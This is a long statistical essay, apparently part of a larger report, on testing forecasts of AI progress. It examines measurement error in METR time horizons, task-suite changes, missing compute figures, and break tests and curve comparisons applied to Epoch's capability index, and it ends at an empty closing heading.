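A cost trend can weaken for reasons that can't be seen in the total cost. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) splits the cost of wind power into components and finds that turbine costs had fallen by about 4% a year, while installation and other equipment costs had not fallen. The paper therefore forecasts that the cost of wind power will level off at around $35 per megawatt-hour. A model with constant drift, fitted only to the total cost, has no floor. Forecasts of AI time horizons could have a similar problem if one source of progress, such as growth in training compute, slows while others continue.

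### Technologies chosen because they improved

Farmer and Lafond removed 13 technologies whose costs had not fallen significantly over the whole record, including nuclear power, whose costs had risen. A forecaster at an earlier date could not have made this selection. Suppose a technology's cost fell by 10% a year for eight years and then rose at the same rate for eight more. Its average change would be zero, so it would be removed from the sample, along with the large errors of every forecast made around year eight.

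If growth rates never changed, this selection would not bias the average forecast error, because it would favour early and late progress equally. But people worry about trend forecasts because progress might stall, and the selection removes the clearest examples of stalling. Even in this favourable sample, forecasts more than 11 years ahead were too optimistic. Lafond and colleagues warn that their data, taken from published examples of experience curves, probably also have a strong sample bias.

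Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, state that the costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant after inflation. They apply trend methods to a small group that has improved steadily, where the methods have done well. They collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6% a year and none was above 6%, but costs fell by 15% a year, so the models that ignored the trend were badly wrong. However, people discuss solar power so often because its trend continued, which makes it weak evidence about how often trends continue in general.

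The AI series that people forecast have gone through a similar selection. Training compute and time horizons attract attention because they have grown quickly for years. Record-only data add another filter, because a company disappears from the series when its models stop improving. A fairer sample would follow every measure that people were tracking at some early date, including those that later stalled.

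## Measurement error in compute and benchmark series

Training compute and time horizon figures are estimates, so part of any forecast error comes from mismeasuring the outcome or the starting value. Some measurement errors shift a whole series without changing its growth rate, but others change the measured growth rate, and a tester can easily mistake this for a change in the pace of AI progress.

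### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR first estimates how long each of the 228 tasks in its suite takes a human. It pays skilled professionals to attempt a task, typically about four times in total, and takes the geometric mean of the completion times from successful attempts. For 29% of the tasks, it has no usable human times and relies on an expert's estimate. Each AI system then attempts every task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.

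METR fits a separate logistic curve to each system's results. The probability that the system completes a task with human time $t$ is

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\ln h-\ln t)}},$$

where $h$ is the 50% time horizon and $\beta$ sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. Setting $p$ to 80% gives the 80% time horizon, $h\,(1/4)^{1/\beta}$. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which METR measured in February 2026, $h$ is 12 hours and the 80% time horizon is about 70 minutes, so $\beta$ is about 0.6.

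In the second step, METR fits a straight line to the logs of the horizons, plotted against release date. METR doesn't use release dates to fit the curves, so the method does not build in the exponential trend. But METR fits the line as if every horizon were exact, so Opus 4.6 counts as much as any other system. Its 95% interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, according to the forum post *I underestimated AI capabilities again*.

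### How far one estimate can move

In March 2026 METR tested how much its results depend on choices in the first step. The result for Opus 4.6 changed the most, because that model was closest to the limit of what the tasks can measure.

| Change to the method | 50% time horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None | 12.0 hours |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as solved | 9 hours |
| Correct for noise in the human times | 7.6 hours |
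| Leave out tasks with public solutions | 7.2 hours |
| Leave out public tasks and correct for noise | 5.3 hours |

Oddly, better performance lowers the 50% time horizon in the second row. A logistic curve predicts almost no failures on very easy tasks, but AI systems occasionally fail them. Those failures flatten the fitted curve, so it crosses 50% at a longer task length. Without them the curve is steeper, so the 50% horizon falls and the 80% horizon almost doubles.

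The human times are also noisy. METR estimated that 80% of individual human attempts are within about a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of 4. The times for the tasks that appear longest are therefore likely to be too high, which inflates the horizons of the strongest systems. To estimate this effect, METR added extra noise to the human times, recorded how much the horizons rose, and extrapolated back to zero noise. The method is rough, and METR could not rule out corrections anywhere from 0% to 60%.

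Most of the effect of leaving out the public tasks comes from four RE-Bench tasks. Opus 4.5 solved them between 0% and 50% of the time, and Opus 4.6 at least 86% of the time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks. A few tasks can therefore change the latest point on the graph by 40%.

Repeating the same tasks doesn't add much precision. Nguyen and Fithian found that when one system attempted the same task several times, it passed every time or failed every time in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent. Greater precision has to come from more tasks, especially long ones.

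### Errors that all systems share

METR's intervals have usually extended about a factor of two in each direction, which is a standard error of about 0.5 doublings. Part of this error is common to all systems because they attempt the same tasks. The measured horizon of system $i$, in base-2 logs, is

$$x_i = y_i + c + u_i,$$

where $y_i$ is the true value, $c$ is the shared error and $u_i$ is the system's own error. Suppose $c$ has a standard deviation of 0.4 and $u_i$ has one of 0.3, which together give 0.5. In a comparison of two systems, $c$ cancels out, and the standard error of the difference is $0.3\sqrt2 = 0.42$. This split is only an illustration, but it fits a January 2026 note in which METR describes the error bars for comparisons between models as "a bit smaller".

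The size of the shared part of the measurement error affects how a tester judges a miss. The March 2025 forecast in the first section missed Claude Opus 4.5 by +1.13 doublings on the newer task suite. If the two systems' measurement errors were independent, with a standard error of 0.5 each, the miss would be 1.6 standard errors, counting measurement error alone. With the split above, it would be 2.7 standard errors. The right figure is probably between these, because the estimates for a system with a one-hour horizon and one with a five-hour horizon depend on partly different tasks.

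A shared error moves the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. For example, METR's horizons would be about 25% longer if METR averaged human times arithmetically instead of geometrically. ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous forum author, found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis. A forecast of the growth rate is much easier to test than a forecast of when AI will reach a one-month horizon, because the date also depends on the level.

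Errors that grow with task length do change the slope. METR has human completion times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. If its estimates for the others are too high, recent systems look better than they are, while older ones are unaffected. On the current suite, the horizon rose from about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6, or 2.65 doublings a year. Using the noise-corrected estimate of 7.6 hours for Opus 4.6 lowers the rate to 2.42. The difference of more than 0.2 doublings a year is as large as the forecast error that would take 33 years of data to detect in the earlier example. ErnestScribbler also notes that METR may have assigned stronger engineers to harder tasks, a bias that the public data cannot rule out.

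Until March 2026, METR's software biased the slope of the trend. It included a penalty on steep curves that METR had meant to be negligible, but the penalty tended to lower the 50% horizons of weak systems and raise those of strong ones.

Pooling more AI results does not average these errors away if the results come from the same source. Costa collected 71 quantitative results on AI progress up to August 2026 and found that 73% came from METR's time horizon programme. On a standard index, the 71 results were as concentrated as results spread evenly over fewer than two sources.

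### When the task suite changes

In January 2026 METR replaced version 1.0 of its task suite with version 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which raised the total from 170 to 228 and the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR then re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of its 33 systems. The estimates for the two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%.

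The trend got steeper because estimates for older systems fell and those for newer ones rose. The estimated doubling time for the period since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131, or from 2.2 doublings a year to 2.8, though the AI systems had not changed. A forecast of growth at the old rate that was exactly right on the old suite would appear almost 0.6 doublings too low after a year if tested against the new one.

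Costa tried to convert one version into the other by regressing the new log horizons on the old ones for the seven systems measured on both. A slope of 1 would mean that the new suite multiplies every horizon by the same factor. The estimate was 1.21, with a 95% interval of 1.02 to 1.39, so three doublings on the old suite correspond to between 3.1 and 4.2 on the new one. Seven systems are too few for a precise conversion. Costa calculated that detecting a slope that differs from 1 by 10% would take about 31 systems.

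A tester should take the starting value, growth rate and outcome from the same version of a series. If the old version no longer exists, the tester should include the uncertainty from converting between versions in the forecast's standard error. Averaging across forecasts does not remove this uncertainty, because every forecast that spans the version change shares it.

Version 1.1 soon had too few hard tasks as well. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called it "nearly saturated". None of its tasks is longer than 30 hours, and Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, leaving five on which a stronger system could show an ability Opus 4.6 lacked. If a system solved every task, the data would put no upper limit on its horizon. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its graph, along with the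 warning about values above 16 hours. By then several newer systems, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, had no published measurement.

Kinniment and colleagues changed the task suite again in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, the update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. It found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially but that models were weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding. Scoring a forecast based on version 1.1 now requires systems measured on both suites, and version 1.1 measured the systems nearest the frontier least reliably.

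### Uneven and bounded scales

The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes that Nguyen and Fithian found would seem to distort METR's trend. They replaced METR's curve with

$$\text{logit}\,p_j(t) = \alpha_j - \beta f(\log_2 t),$$

where $\alpha_j$ is the ability of system $j$ and $f$ converts human time into difficulty for AI. METR's method assumes that $f$ is a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian let the data choose any shape that never falls, and the same shape applies to all systems. Their version predicted results on held-out tasks better than a straight line did on all 12 of their measures. It substantially changed the horizons of six systems that METR had put between 2 and 15 minutes, and some moved outside METR's 95% intervals.

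But the abilities $\alpha_j$, after rescaling, matched METR's published log horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). METR's straight line cuts through the flat stretch, so its published number works much like a general ability score expressed in minutes. This helps tests of METR's trend, because the published series doesn't rise through the easy stretch as quickly as the corrected horizons do, but it makes it harder to interpret a value of 10 minutes literally. Nothing guarantees that $f$ stays close to straight for tasks that take weeks.

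Percentage scores have a similar problem, which the logit only partly solves. Costa compared six systems' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, with their scores on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. A slope of 1 again means the new test is a shifted version of the old one.

| Scale | Slope of MMLU-Pro on MMLU |
|---|---|
| Logit | 0.98 |
| Probit | 1.04 |
| Raw percentage | 1.31 |
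| Logarithm | 1.98 |

The probit is an S-shaped conversion like the logit, but based on the normal distribution. On either scale, a forecaster could join the two series with a constant shift, while on the other two the same data seem to show faster progress on the new test. Six systems are too few to settle the question, since the logit comparison had only about a 6% chance of detecting a departure as small as the one Costa observed.

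Assuming the wrong ceiling can make progress appear to slow, even on the logit scale. Suppose 3% of a benchmark's answer key is wrong, so a perfect model scores 97%. If scores rise from 80% to 96%, the raw logit increases by 1.8, but after rescaling to the true ceiling it increases by 3.0. A tester who assumes a ceiling of 100% therefore misses 40% of the progress, mostly at the end of the series. METR's logistic curve also assumes a ceiling of 100%, so it fits poorly when systems fail very easy tasks.

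A score of zero also causes trouble because it has no logit. In one of METR's new tests, AI models designed evaluations for METR's researchers, who judged none of the evaluations useful. A trend for that ability cannot start until some model scores above zero. A latent scale such as the ECI avoids this by combining easy and hard benchmarks, so that few systems score zero or 100% on all of them.

### Missing compute figures

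Outside estimates of training compute often multiply the number of chips by their speed, the training time and the share of the chips' capacity in use. The errors in these factors add on a log scale. If each of the four has an independent standard error of 0.3 doublings, or about 23%, the product has a standard error of 0.6 doublings, or a factor of about 1.5. If an assumption, such as the share of capacity in use, is off by the same factor for every model, it shifts the whole series but doesn't change the estimated growth rate.

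Missing figures are harder to deal with because they are not missing at random. Of the 62 systems in Costa's audit, all 35 with open weights have compute estimates, but 19 of the 27 closed ones do not, including every closed system from 2026. Few systems in the audit have both a compute estimate and a METR time horizon because all those with a time horizon are closed.

The recorded frontier of compute is therefore the largest run that outsiders can estimate. In July 2026 that was still Grok 4, which METR had measured a year earlier. Fivefold annual growth would have implied a run of about 2.5×10²⁷ FLOP by then. The record alone is not enough to tell whether growth had slowed or companies had trained larger models without publishing enough for anyone to estimate their size.

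### Series that can only rise

A frontier series keeps only the systems that beat all earlier ones, so measurement noise raises it on average. If several equally good systems have independent measurement errors, the one with the largest upward error sets the record. With an error of 0.3 doublings per system, the best of two is too high by 0.17 doublings on average, the best of five by 0.35 and the best of ten by 0.46. If METR measured two such systems in one year and ten in a later year, the larger number of systems would add an average of 0.29 doublings to the frontier's measured rise.

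A list of records also has no entries during a stall, because it omits systems that fail to set a record. Scoring forecasts only on the dates of new records therefore excludes the periods when progress stopped. It is better to score forecasts against the current record on fixed dates, such as the end of each quarter, and count an unchanged record as no growth.

Using fixed dates works only if someone measures nearly every strong system. METR warns readers not to treat its page as a complete record of the most capable models, because it has limited capacity and may skip releases. A quarter with no increase in time horizon may therefore mean that METR had not measured the new best model. If a system that other evaluations rank above METR's current leader came out during that quarter, the tester should treat the quarter as missing data.

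### Noise that looks like fading shocks

Measurement noise makes a random walk zigzag, as in the earlier example of yearly values, and the effect is stronger when systems come out close together. If each measurement has an independent error with standard deviation $\sigma_u$, successive changes have a correlation of

$$-\frac{\sigma_u^2}{K^2\Delta+2\sigma_u^2},$$

where $\Delta$ is the time between systems in years and $K$ is the yearly volatility. As the gap shrinks, real shocks have less time to build up but the noise stays the same, and the correlation approaches −0.5. The table uses $K=0.41$ and $\sigma_u=0.3$.

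| Time between systems | Share of the changes' variance that is noise | Correlation of successive changes | Estimate of $K$ if the tester ignores noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 52% | −0.26 | 0.59 |
| 6 months | 68% | −0.34 | 0.73 |
| 2 months | 87% | −0.43 | 1.12 |

The closer this correlation is to −0.5, the more often the Dickey-Fuller test wrongly rejects a random walk, because noise resembles shocks that fade. The forecaster then uses a fixed trend, which gives a narrow forecast interval.

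Noise has the opposite effect on a forecaster who already assumes a random walk. The usual formula treats the noise as permanent shocks that build up with lead time, whereas a forecast includes only the noise in its starting value, its slope and the outcome. With a record of length $D$, the correct variance is

$$K^2\left(h+\frac{h^2}{D}\right)+2\sigma_u^2\left(1+\frac hD+\frac{h^2}{D^2}\right).$$

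For a forecast three years ahead from eight years of data, the standard error is 0.98 doublings. A forecaster who estimated $K$ from systems two months apart and ignored the noise would get about 2.27. The 95% interval would then extend a factor of 22 in each direction instead of 3.8, so almost no outcome could contradict the forecast.

The t-test on one-period errors, recommended earlier to avoid overlap, also becomes too conservative. With fifteen yearly errors and the same noise, the naive standard error of the mean is about 39% too large, because successive measurement errors mostly cancel in the mean. The test rarely rejects an unbiased forecast, but it can miss a bias that a correct standard error would detect.

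The tester can estimate the noise and the volatility separately by subtracting the drift from each change, squaring the result, and regressing it on the length of the gap. With the drift removed, the expected squared change over a gap of length $\Delta$ is $K^2\Delta+2\sigma_u^2$, so the slope estimates $K^2$ and the intercept estimates twice the noise variance. Estimates from a single short series will be rough, so the tester should compare the noise estimate with METR's published intervals and try several values in the simulations.

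Allowing for noise also changes the forecast's starting point. The best one is a weighted average of the latest measurement and earlier ones moved forward along the trend, rather than the latest measurement alone. With the figures above, the latest measurement gets 72% of the weight if measurements are yearly and 42% if there is a new system every two months.

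## Testing whether AI progress has sped up or slowed

A noisy series grows faster in some stretches than in others even if its underlying trend hasn't changed. To claim that AI progress has sped up, a forecaster has to show that the difference in growth is larger than chance would produce. The result depends on how the forecaster chose the date of the change, whether a smooth curve would fit just as well, and whether shocks to the series fade.

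### A change of slope at a known date

The Chow test compares one straight line through the whole record with a line that can change at a date chosen in advance. If $S_0$ is the sum of squared residuals from the single line and $S_1$ is the sum from the more flexible one, then

$$F = \frac{(S_0-S_1)/q}{S_1/(n-p)},$$

where $n$ is the number of points, $q$ is the number of extra coefficients and $p$ is the total number of coefficients in the flexible line. For a line that bends without jumping, the tester adds the regressor $\max(0,\,t-t^*)$, where $t^*$ is the date of the bend, so $q=1$ and $p=3$. Two separate lines can also differ in level, so for them $q=2$ and $p=4$.

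Epoch AI published ECI scores for the 17 models that set a record between December 2021 and November 2025, from Gopher at 104 points to Gemini 3 Pro at 154. A single line through them rises by 10.9 points a year. OpenAI released the first reasoning models on 12 September 2024, a natural date to test because the reason for choosing it doesn't depend on the scores. A line that bends on that date rises by 9.1 points a year before it and 16.8 after it, and lowers the sum of squared residuals from 237 to 159. The $F$-statistic is 6.9, above the 5% cut-off of 4.60, and the p-value is 2%.

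### Searching for the date

Someone who sees a bend in a graph and then runs a Chow test at that point has in effect searched every date by eye. The largest $F$ over many dates tends to be larger than the $F$ at a date fixed in advance, so it needs a higher cut-off. Andrews worked out the distribution of this largest $F$ in 1993 and, in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (2003), corrected one set of cut-offs that were too small. With eight changing coefficients, the old cut-offs made a nominal 5% test reject 8.4% of the time when there was no break.

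The table gives approximate 5% cut-offs for detecting a single change in growth when the search excludes the first and last 15% of the record. The last column shows how often a search using the ordinary cut-off finds a change that is not there.

| Series | Cut-off, date known | Cut-off, date searched | False alarms with the ordinary cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed trend, long record | 3.84 | 6.4 | 19% |
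| Fixed trend, 17 evenly spaced points | 4.60 | 8.8 | 20% |
| Random walk with drift, long record | 3.84 | 8.7 | About 40% |

Epoch AI searched 5,000 dates for a bend in the ECI trend and found that 8 April 2024 fit best. Growth then rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year, which Epoch describes as a 90% acceleration. The $F$ statistic for this bend is about 10. Epoch's search left out only the first and last 10% of the dates, which raises the significance cut-off for 17 evenly spaced points to about 9.5. The acceleration is therefore only just significant, with a p-value of about 4%, assuming independent deviations from a fixed trend.

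Epoch AI compared the two models by AIC and BIC instead of using this test. Both measure how badly a model fits and add a penalty for each coefficient, so lower is better. The bent line scored lower on both, with an AIC of 43.6 against 48.8 for the straight line and a BIC of 47.0 against 50.4. But the penalties count the date of the bend as one ordinary coefficient, which is too lenient because the date was chosen by searching. With 17 evenly spaced points and no real change, a bent line would have the lower AIC in up to a third of series and the lower BIC in up to a sixth.

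Epoch also refitted the trend lines to 2,000 resampled datasets, and the bent line had the lower AIC in 90% of them. This shows that the bend does not depend on one or two AI models. The test can't measure how often a bend would appear by chance, because every resampled dataset comes from data that already contain the bend. The 90% ranges from resampling were wide, from 1.3 to 3.1 for the speed-up factor and from March 2023 to August 2024 for the date of the bend.

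That whole range of dates comes before the first reasoning model. One possible reason is that Epoch's fitted line could change slope but not jump. If scores jumped in September 2024 and then grew faster, the steeper line, extended backwards, would meet the old one several months before the jump.

Ho and colleagues measured how often their method gives false alarms. They fitted a line with one break to the capability scores behind the ECI and planned to flag an acceleration if the slope at least doubled. In simulations with a true doubling and moderate noise, the method flagged it within two to three months. In simulations with no acceleration, it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. If a real acceleration had a prior probability of 10% and the method always detected one, a flag would raise the probability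 to only 23%. On the real data, the break was in April 2024 and the slope rose by a factor of 1.95, just short of the threshold. Ho and colleagues call the method ad hoc and recommend it only for flagging cases that need more investigation.

A break near the end of the record is the hardest kind to test, because only a few points determine the new slope. In April 2026 Anthropic reported such a test for its model Claude Mythos Preview, using its own version of the ECI built mostly from internal benchmarks. It tried placing the break at each of the three preceding models, so the later slope rested on at most four models. The slope rose by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3, depending on the breakpoint. Anthropic also refitted the index at each earlier release date, using only the data available then, to check whether every new model had looked like a break when it came out. More people who claim an acceleration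 should run this kind of hindcast.

The bend did not continue with the next model, Claude Opus 4.7. In a later calculation, quoted in the discussion under the forum post *Over eight months of progress in two*, Anthropic extended a line through eight earlier models, which rises by 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line, or about five months ahead, while Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above it. Because Opus 4.7 scored below Mythos Preview, it set no record and did not affect the slope ratio. There may have been no break on Epoch's public index, where outside estimates reported by Todd in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* put Mythos Preview on the existing trend.

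### Smooth curves that look like breaks

The series 0, 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, 36, 49, 64 has no break, because each yearly increase is two larger than the last. But a line that bends in the middle year removes 93% of the squared residuals left by a single straight line, giving $F = 77$. A break test would correctly reject the straight line but also give a break date, even though the trend did not change abruptly in any year.

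Vera-Valdés (2026) proved in *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends* that this happens in general. If a trend curves smoothly upwards and the deviations from it are stationary, allowing a break always removes at least a fixed share of the squared residuals. The largest $F$ then grows without limit as the record gets longer, so the test eventually rejects the hypothesis of no break with near certainty. If the trend is straight, that share shrinks to zero. A significant break test is therefore evidence that growth changed, but not that it changed suddenly.

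If a trend is quadratic and the data are evenly spaced, the best-fitting bend is always in the middle of the data, so it moves later as data accumulate, whereas a real break stays at the same date. The middle one of the 17 ECI records came out in May 2024, about six weeks after Epoch's estimated break. A smooth curve would produce this, but a real break could also have happened there. Repeating the search in 2027 with more data would help to distinguish the two.

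Vera-Valdés recommends testing for curvature directly, for example by adding a squared time term to the straight line and testing its coefficient. For the 17 ECI records, this gives growth that rises smoothly from 6 to 16 points a year, with a p-value of 5.3%. The curve's AIC is 46.1, compared with 48.8 for the straight line and 43.6 for the bent line. The bent line's lead of 2.5 over the curve is small, especially since the date of its bend was free to vary. Epoch AI acknowledged that it had not compared its bent line with a smooth curve.

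Climate scientists have also disagreed about whether warming has accelerated, though they have far more data. Vera-Valdés tested for acceleration in five monthly temperature series from 1970 to 2025, after allowing for El Niño and the solar cycle, and repeated the test for each of 432 monthly end dates. At the ordinary 5% level, the acceleration became significant between 2016 and 2023, depending on the series. But repeating a test this many times makes a false positive more likely. After a correction for this, the acceleration did not become significant until 2023 or 2024 in three series, and it never did in the other two. People also recheck AI trends after every major release, usually without such a correction.

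### When shocks are permanent

A random walk drifts away from any fitted line for long periods, which a break test can mistake for changes in slope. The method of Perron and Yabu, described earlier for testing a slope without choosing a model, has a version for this problem, in which the trend includes the bend. If shocks are permanent, the test amounts to comparing average growth before and after the date. The standard error of the difference is

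$$K\sqrt{\frac1{D_0}+\frac1{D_1}},$$

where $K$ is the typical yearly shock and $D_0$ and $D_1$ are the lengths of the two stretches in years.

The ECI record rose by 9.9 points a year from Gopher to GPT-4 Turbo, which came out the day after Epoch's break, and by 16.6 a year from there to Gemini 3 Pro. These periods lasted 2.34 and 1.61 years, so the standard error of the difference is $1.02K$. The difference of 6.7 points is significant only if $K$ is below 3.3 points, or below about 2.2 after allowing for the search for the break date. Two gaps of about a year give a rough estimate of $K$. The record rose by 7.2 points from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and by 0.8 from GPT-4 to Claude 3 Opus, which suggests that $K$ is about 4.5 points, including measurement error. With a $K$ of that size, the difference in growth is only 1.4 standard errors. The evidence for an acceleration in this index therefore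 depends on most of its shocks being temporary.

Uneven noise also makes the ordinary cut-offs unreliable. In Epoch's bent-line fit, three of the earliest models (Gopher, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) account for three quarters of the squared residuals. O'Reilly and Whelan (2005), in *Testing Parameter Stability*, found that Andrews's cut-offs perform poorly when a series is persistent or its noise changes in size. They proposed a wild bootstrap, which creates artificial series by multiplying each residual by a random number, often +1 or −1, so that large and small residuals stay where they occurred. The tester then searches each artificial series for a break and takes the cut-off from those results.

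### Eight curves scored on later data

The most thorough study of whether AI progress has sped up is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026). It fitted eight curves to four measures of capability and compared how well they predicted later data, without using break tests.

The measures were the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizons on its newer task suite, an index combining several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. The table describes the eight curves.

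| Curve | How growth behaves |
|---|---|
| Single line | Constant |
| Two lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest | Constant for each group, with a possible jump between them |
| Line with at most one break, if BIC favours a break | Constant, or changes once |
| Line plus a $t\ln t$ term | Increases, but more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | Increases by the same amount every year |
| Power law | Increases at a pace set by the data |
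| Exponential | Increases by the same percentage every year |
| Hyperbolic | Becomes infinite at a finite date |

In each hindcast, Epoch AI fitted the curves to the data up to some date and scored them on all the data from the next three, six, nine or twelve months. It then added one observation to the fitting data and repeated the process. Epoch AI chose six months as its main lead time before comparing the results. It repeated the analysis with four versions of each dataset: models that set a record, the main numbered releases of three companies, the record on each day, and a daily series that rises evenly between records. The last version prevents frequent releases from looking like fast progress.

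The two-line curve predicted best for the ECI, time horizons and mathematics. Reasoning models started from a higher level than other models and improved two to three times as fast. On WeirdML, a single line predicted best. Epoch AI suggests this may be because WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. But WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the study could easily have missed a change there.

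Scoring forecasts on later data is better than comparing AIC, because extra flexibility helps a curve only if it improves the forecasts. However, the six-month windows overlap. The earliest forecast dates ranged from January 2024 for time horizons to January 2025 for WeirdML, so each measure has only two to four six-month stretches that do not overlap. A sign test needs six wins out of six to reach the 5% level, so the two-line curve could not reach it even by winning all of them.

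The three favourable measures also share data, so together they are weaker evidence than three independent results would be. The mathematics index includes FrontierMath, MATH Level 5 and a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition, and Ho and colleagues used all three benchmarks to help build the capability scale behind the ECI.

The two-line curve also benefits from hindsight, since Epoch included it because reasoning models had turned out to be important. A forecaster in early 2024, before the first reasoning models came out, would have needed to predict the new kind of model as well as its growth rate. The comparison therefore shows only that distinguishing the two groups has been useful since late 2024.

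Epoch AI checked its rankings of the curves by leaving out one observation at a time, or a tenth of the daily data. If a curve beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials, Epoch counted it among the best. With 20 observations or fewer, beating the winner in a single trial is enough. Epoch calls this an approximate technique, not a formal statistical test. On each of the three measures, several other curves with increasing growth were also among the best, so the study could not establish how fast progress is now. Five of the eight curves can only speed up, and none levels off, so the study was not designed to detect an approaching ceiling.

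### Four curves through the same time horizons

In the forum post *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) asked whether time horizons are still speeding up. Moss merged METR's two steps into a single model that gives each task a difficulty and each system an ability. Moss tried four curves for ability over time: a line, a quadratic, a power law and an S-curve. The data ended with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025.

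All four fitted about equally well. Their predictive scores, estimated by leaving out one observation at a time, differed by at most about six points, and their predicted success rates were about equally accurate. With the line, time horizons doubled every 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1).

The average forecast dates given earlier differ by years. The 95% interval for reaching a time horizon of 125 years runs from June 2031 to October 2033 with the line and from July 2028 to March 2032 with the quadratic. The S-curve almost never reaches a time horizon of even one month. Moss also tried a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date, but the data barely changed the range of dates assumed at the start, so they contained almost no information about that date. Moss notes that the 95% intervals are too narrow because the analysis treats the human completion times as exact.

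The near-tie is not very surprising, because Moss's model lets each system deviate from the curve. When one result is left out, the system's other results largely determine its estimated ability, whatever the shape of the trend. Leaving out single observations is therefore a weak test of which curve will forecast best. Epoch used a harder test, leaving out all the systems after some date.

The two studies are compatible. Epoch compared progress with a line fitted to data since 2023 and found that growth had sped up. Moss's main data begin at roughly the point where growth had already sped up, and a straight line fits them well. When Moss added older systems, the trend had a kink that a single smooth curve did not fit well. Both analyses support faster growth since about 2024, but neither can establish whether growth is still speeding up. Moss's line has a doubling time of 4.3 months, the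 same as METR's trend since 2023, compared with seven months for the original trend since 2019.

### A test of the S-curve

Ge and colleagues argued in February 2026 that the evidence also fitted a slowdown. Their S-curve has the form

$$h(d) = \frac{\gamma}{1+e^{-(\delta_1 d+\delta_2)}},$$

where $h$ is the time horizon, $d$ is the release date, $\gamma$ is the ceiling, and $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ set the speed and timing of the rise. Growth in minutes is fastest when the curve reaches half its ceiling, which they put at 6 June 2025. They fitted the curve to 15 record-setting systems, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025.

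The fit minimises squared errors in raw minutes, which largely determines the result. A 10% error on a system with a 160-minute time horizon counts about a thousand times as much as a 10% error on one with a 5-minute horizon, so the fit depends almost entirely on the last few systems. Refitting the curve to METR's published values, with the same turning point, gives a ceiling of about 205 minutes. For GPT-4, the curve gives less than half a minute, whereas METR measured more than five minutes. For GPT-2, it is too low by about 13 doublings, but this adds almost nothing to the total error in minutes.

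METR's time-horizon measurements are closer to equally precise in percentage terms than in minutes, which favours squared error in logs over squared error in minutes. The apparent flattening rests on GPT-5 at 137 minutes and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 162 minutes three and a half months later. That is an 18% rise, compared with about 40% if the time horizon doubles every seven months, but METR's interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max ran from 75 to 348 minutes, which includes a 40% rise.

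Measured by squared error, the S-curve typically misses by 5 minutes and METR's exponential by 18. Ge and colleagues acknowledged that this comparison was not fair. The S-curve also has an extra coefficient, and they said the small dataset forced them to score the curves on the data used to fit them.

Their larger argument does not depend on this curve. They proposed that AI capability is the product of separate technologies, such as the base model and its training in reasoning, each of which follows its own S-curve. They proved that if the turning points are evenly spaced, the product looks roughly exponential until the last turning point and then flattens. A long exponential record would then show only that new technologies had kept arriving in time to sustain the growth. When they fitted this model to METR's data, it put the turning point for base models in November 2024 and the one for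 reasoning in June 2026. Its forecasts stayed close to METR's until about July 2026, so nobody could have used earlier results to tell which forecast was more accurate.

The simple S-curve failed sooner. METR measured Claude Opus 4.5, released five days after the last of the 15 systems, at 289 minutes, above the curve's ceiling of 205 minutes. That measurement alone did not refute the curve, because its interval began at 109 minutes. By February 2026 the curve had reached about three hours, while METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours.

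Part of that gap comes from METR's new task suite, which raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. Raising the curve by the same percentage puts its February value at 4.7 hours and its ceiling at 5.3 hours. The error is then +1.4 doublings, and the ceiling is at the lower end of METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6. By May, time horizons were becoming too long to measure, which is hard to reconcile with any ceiling near five hours.

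Like the S-curve, the seven-month exponential gives about three hours for February 2026 when extended for a year from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 56 minutes, so Opus 4.6 counts equally against both. The exponential can be made to fit by raising its growth rate, while the S-curve needs a new ceiling. The model with separate technologies is harder to judge. METR's November 2026 update found some capabilities still growing exponentially, which is evidence against a general plateau in mid-2026, but a new technology could always explain continued growth. To make the model testable, its supporters would have to say in advance what counts as a new technology.

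### What a test fixed in advance would need

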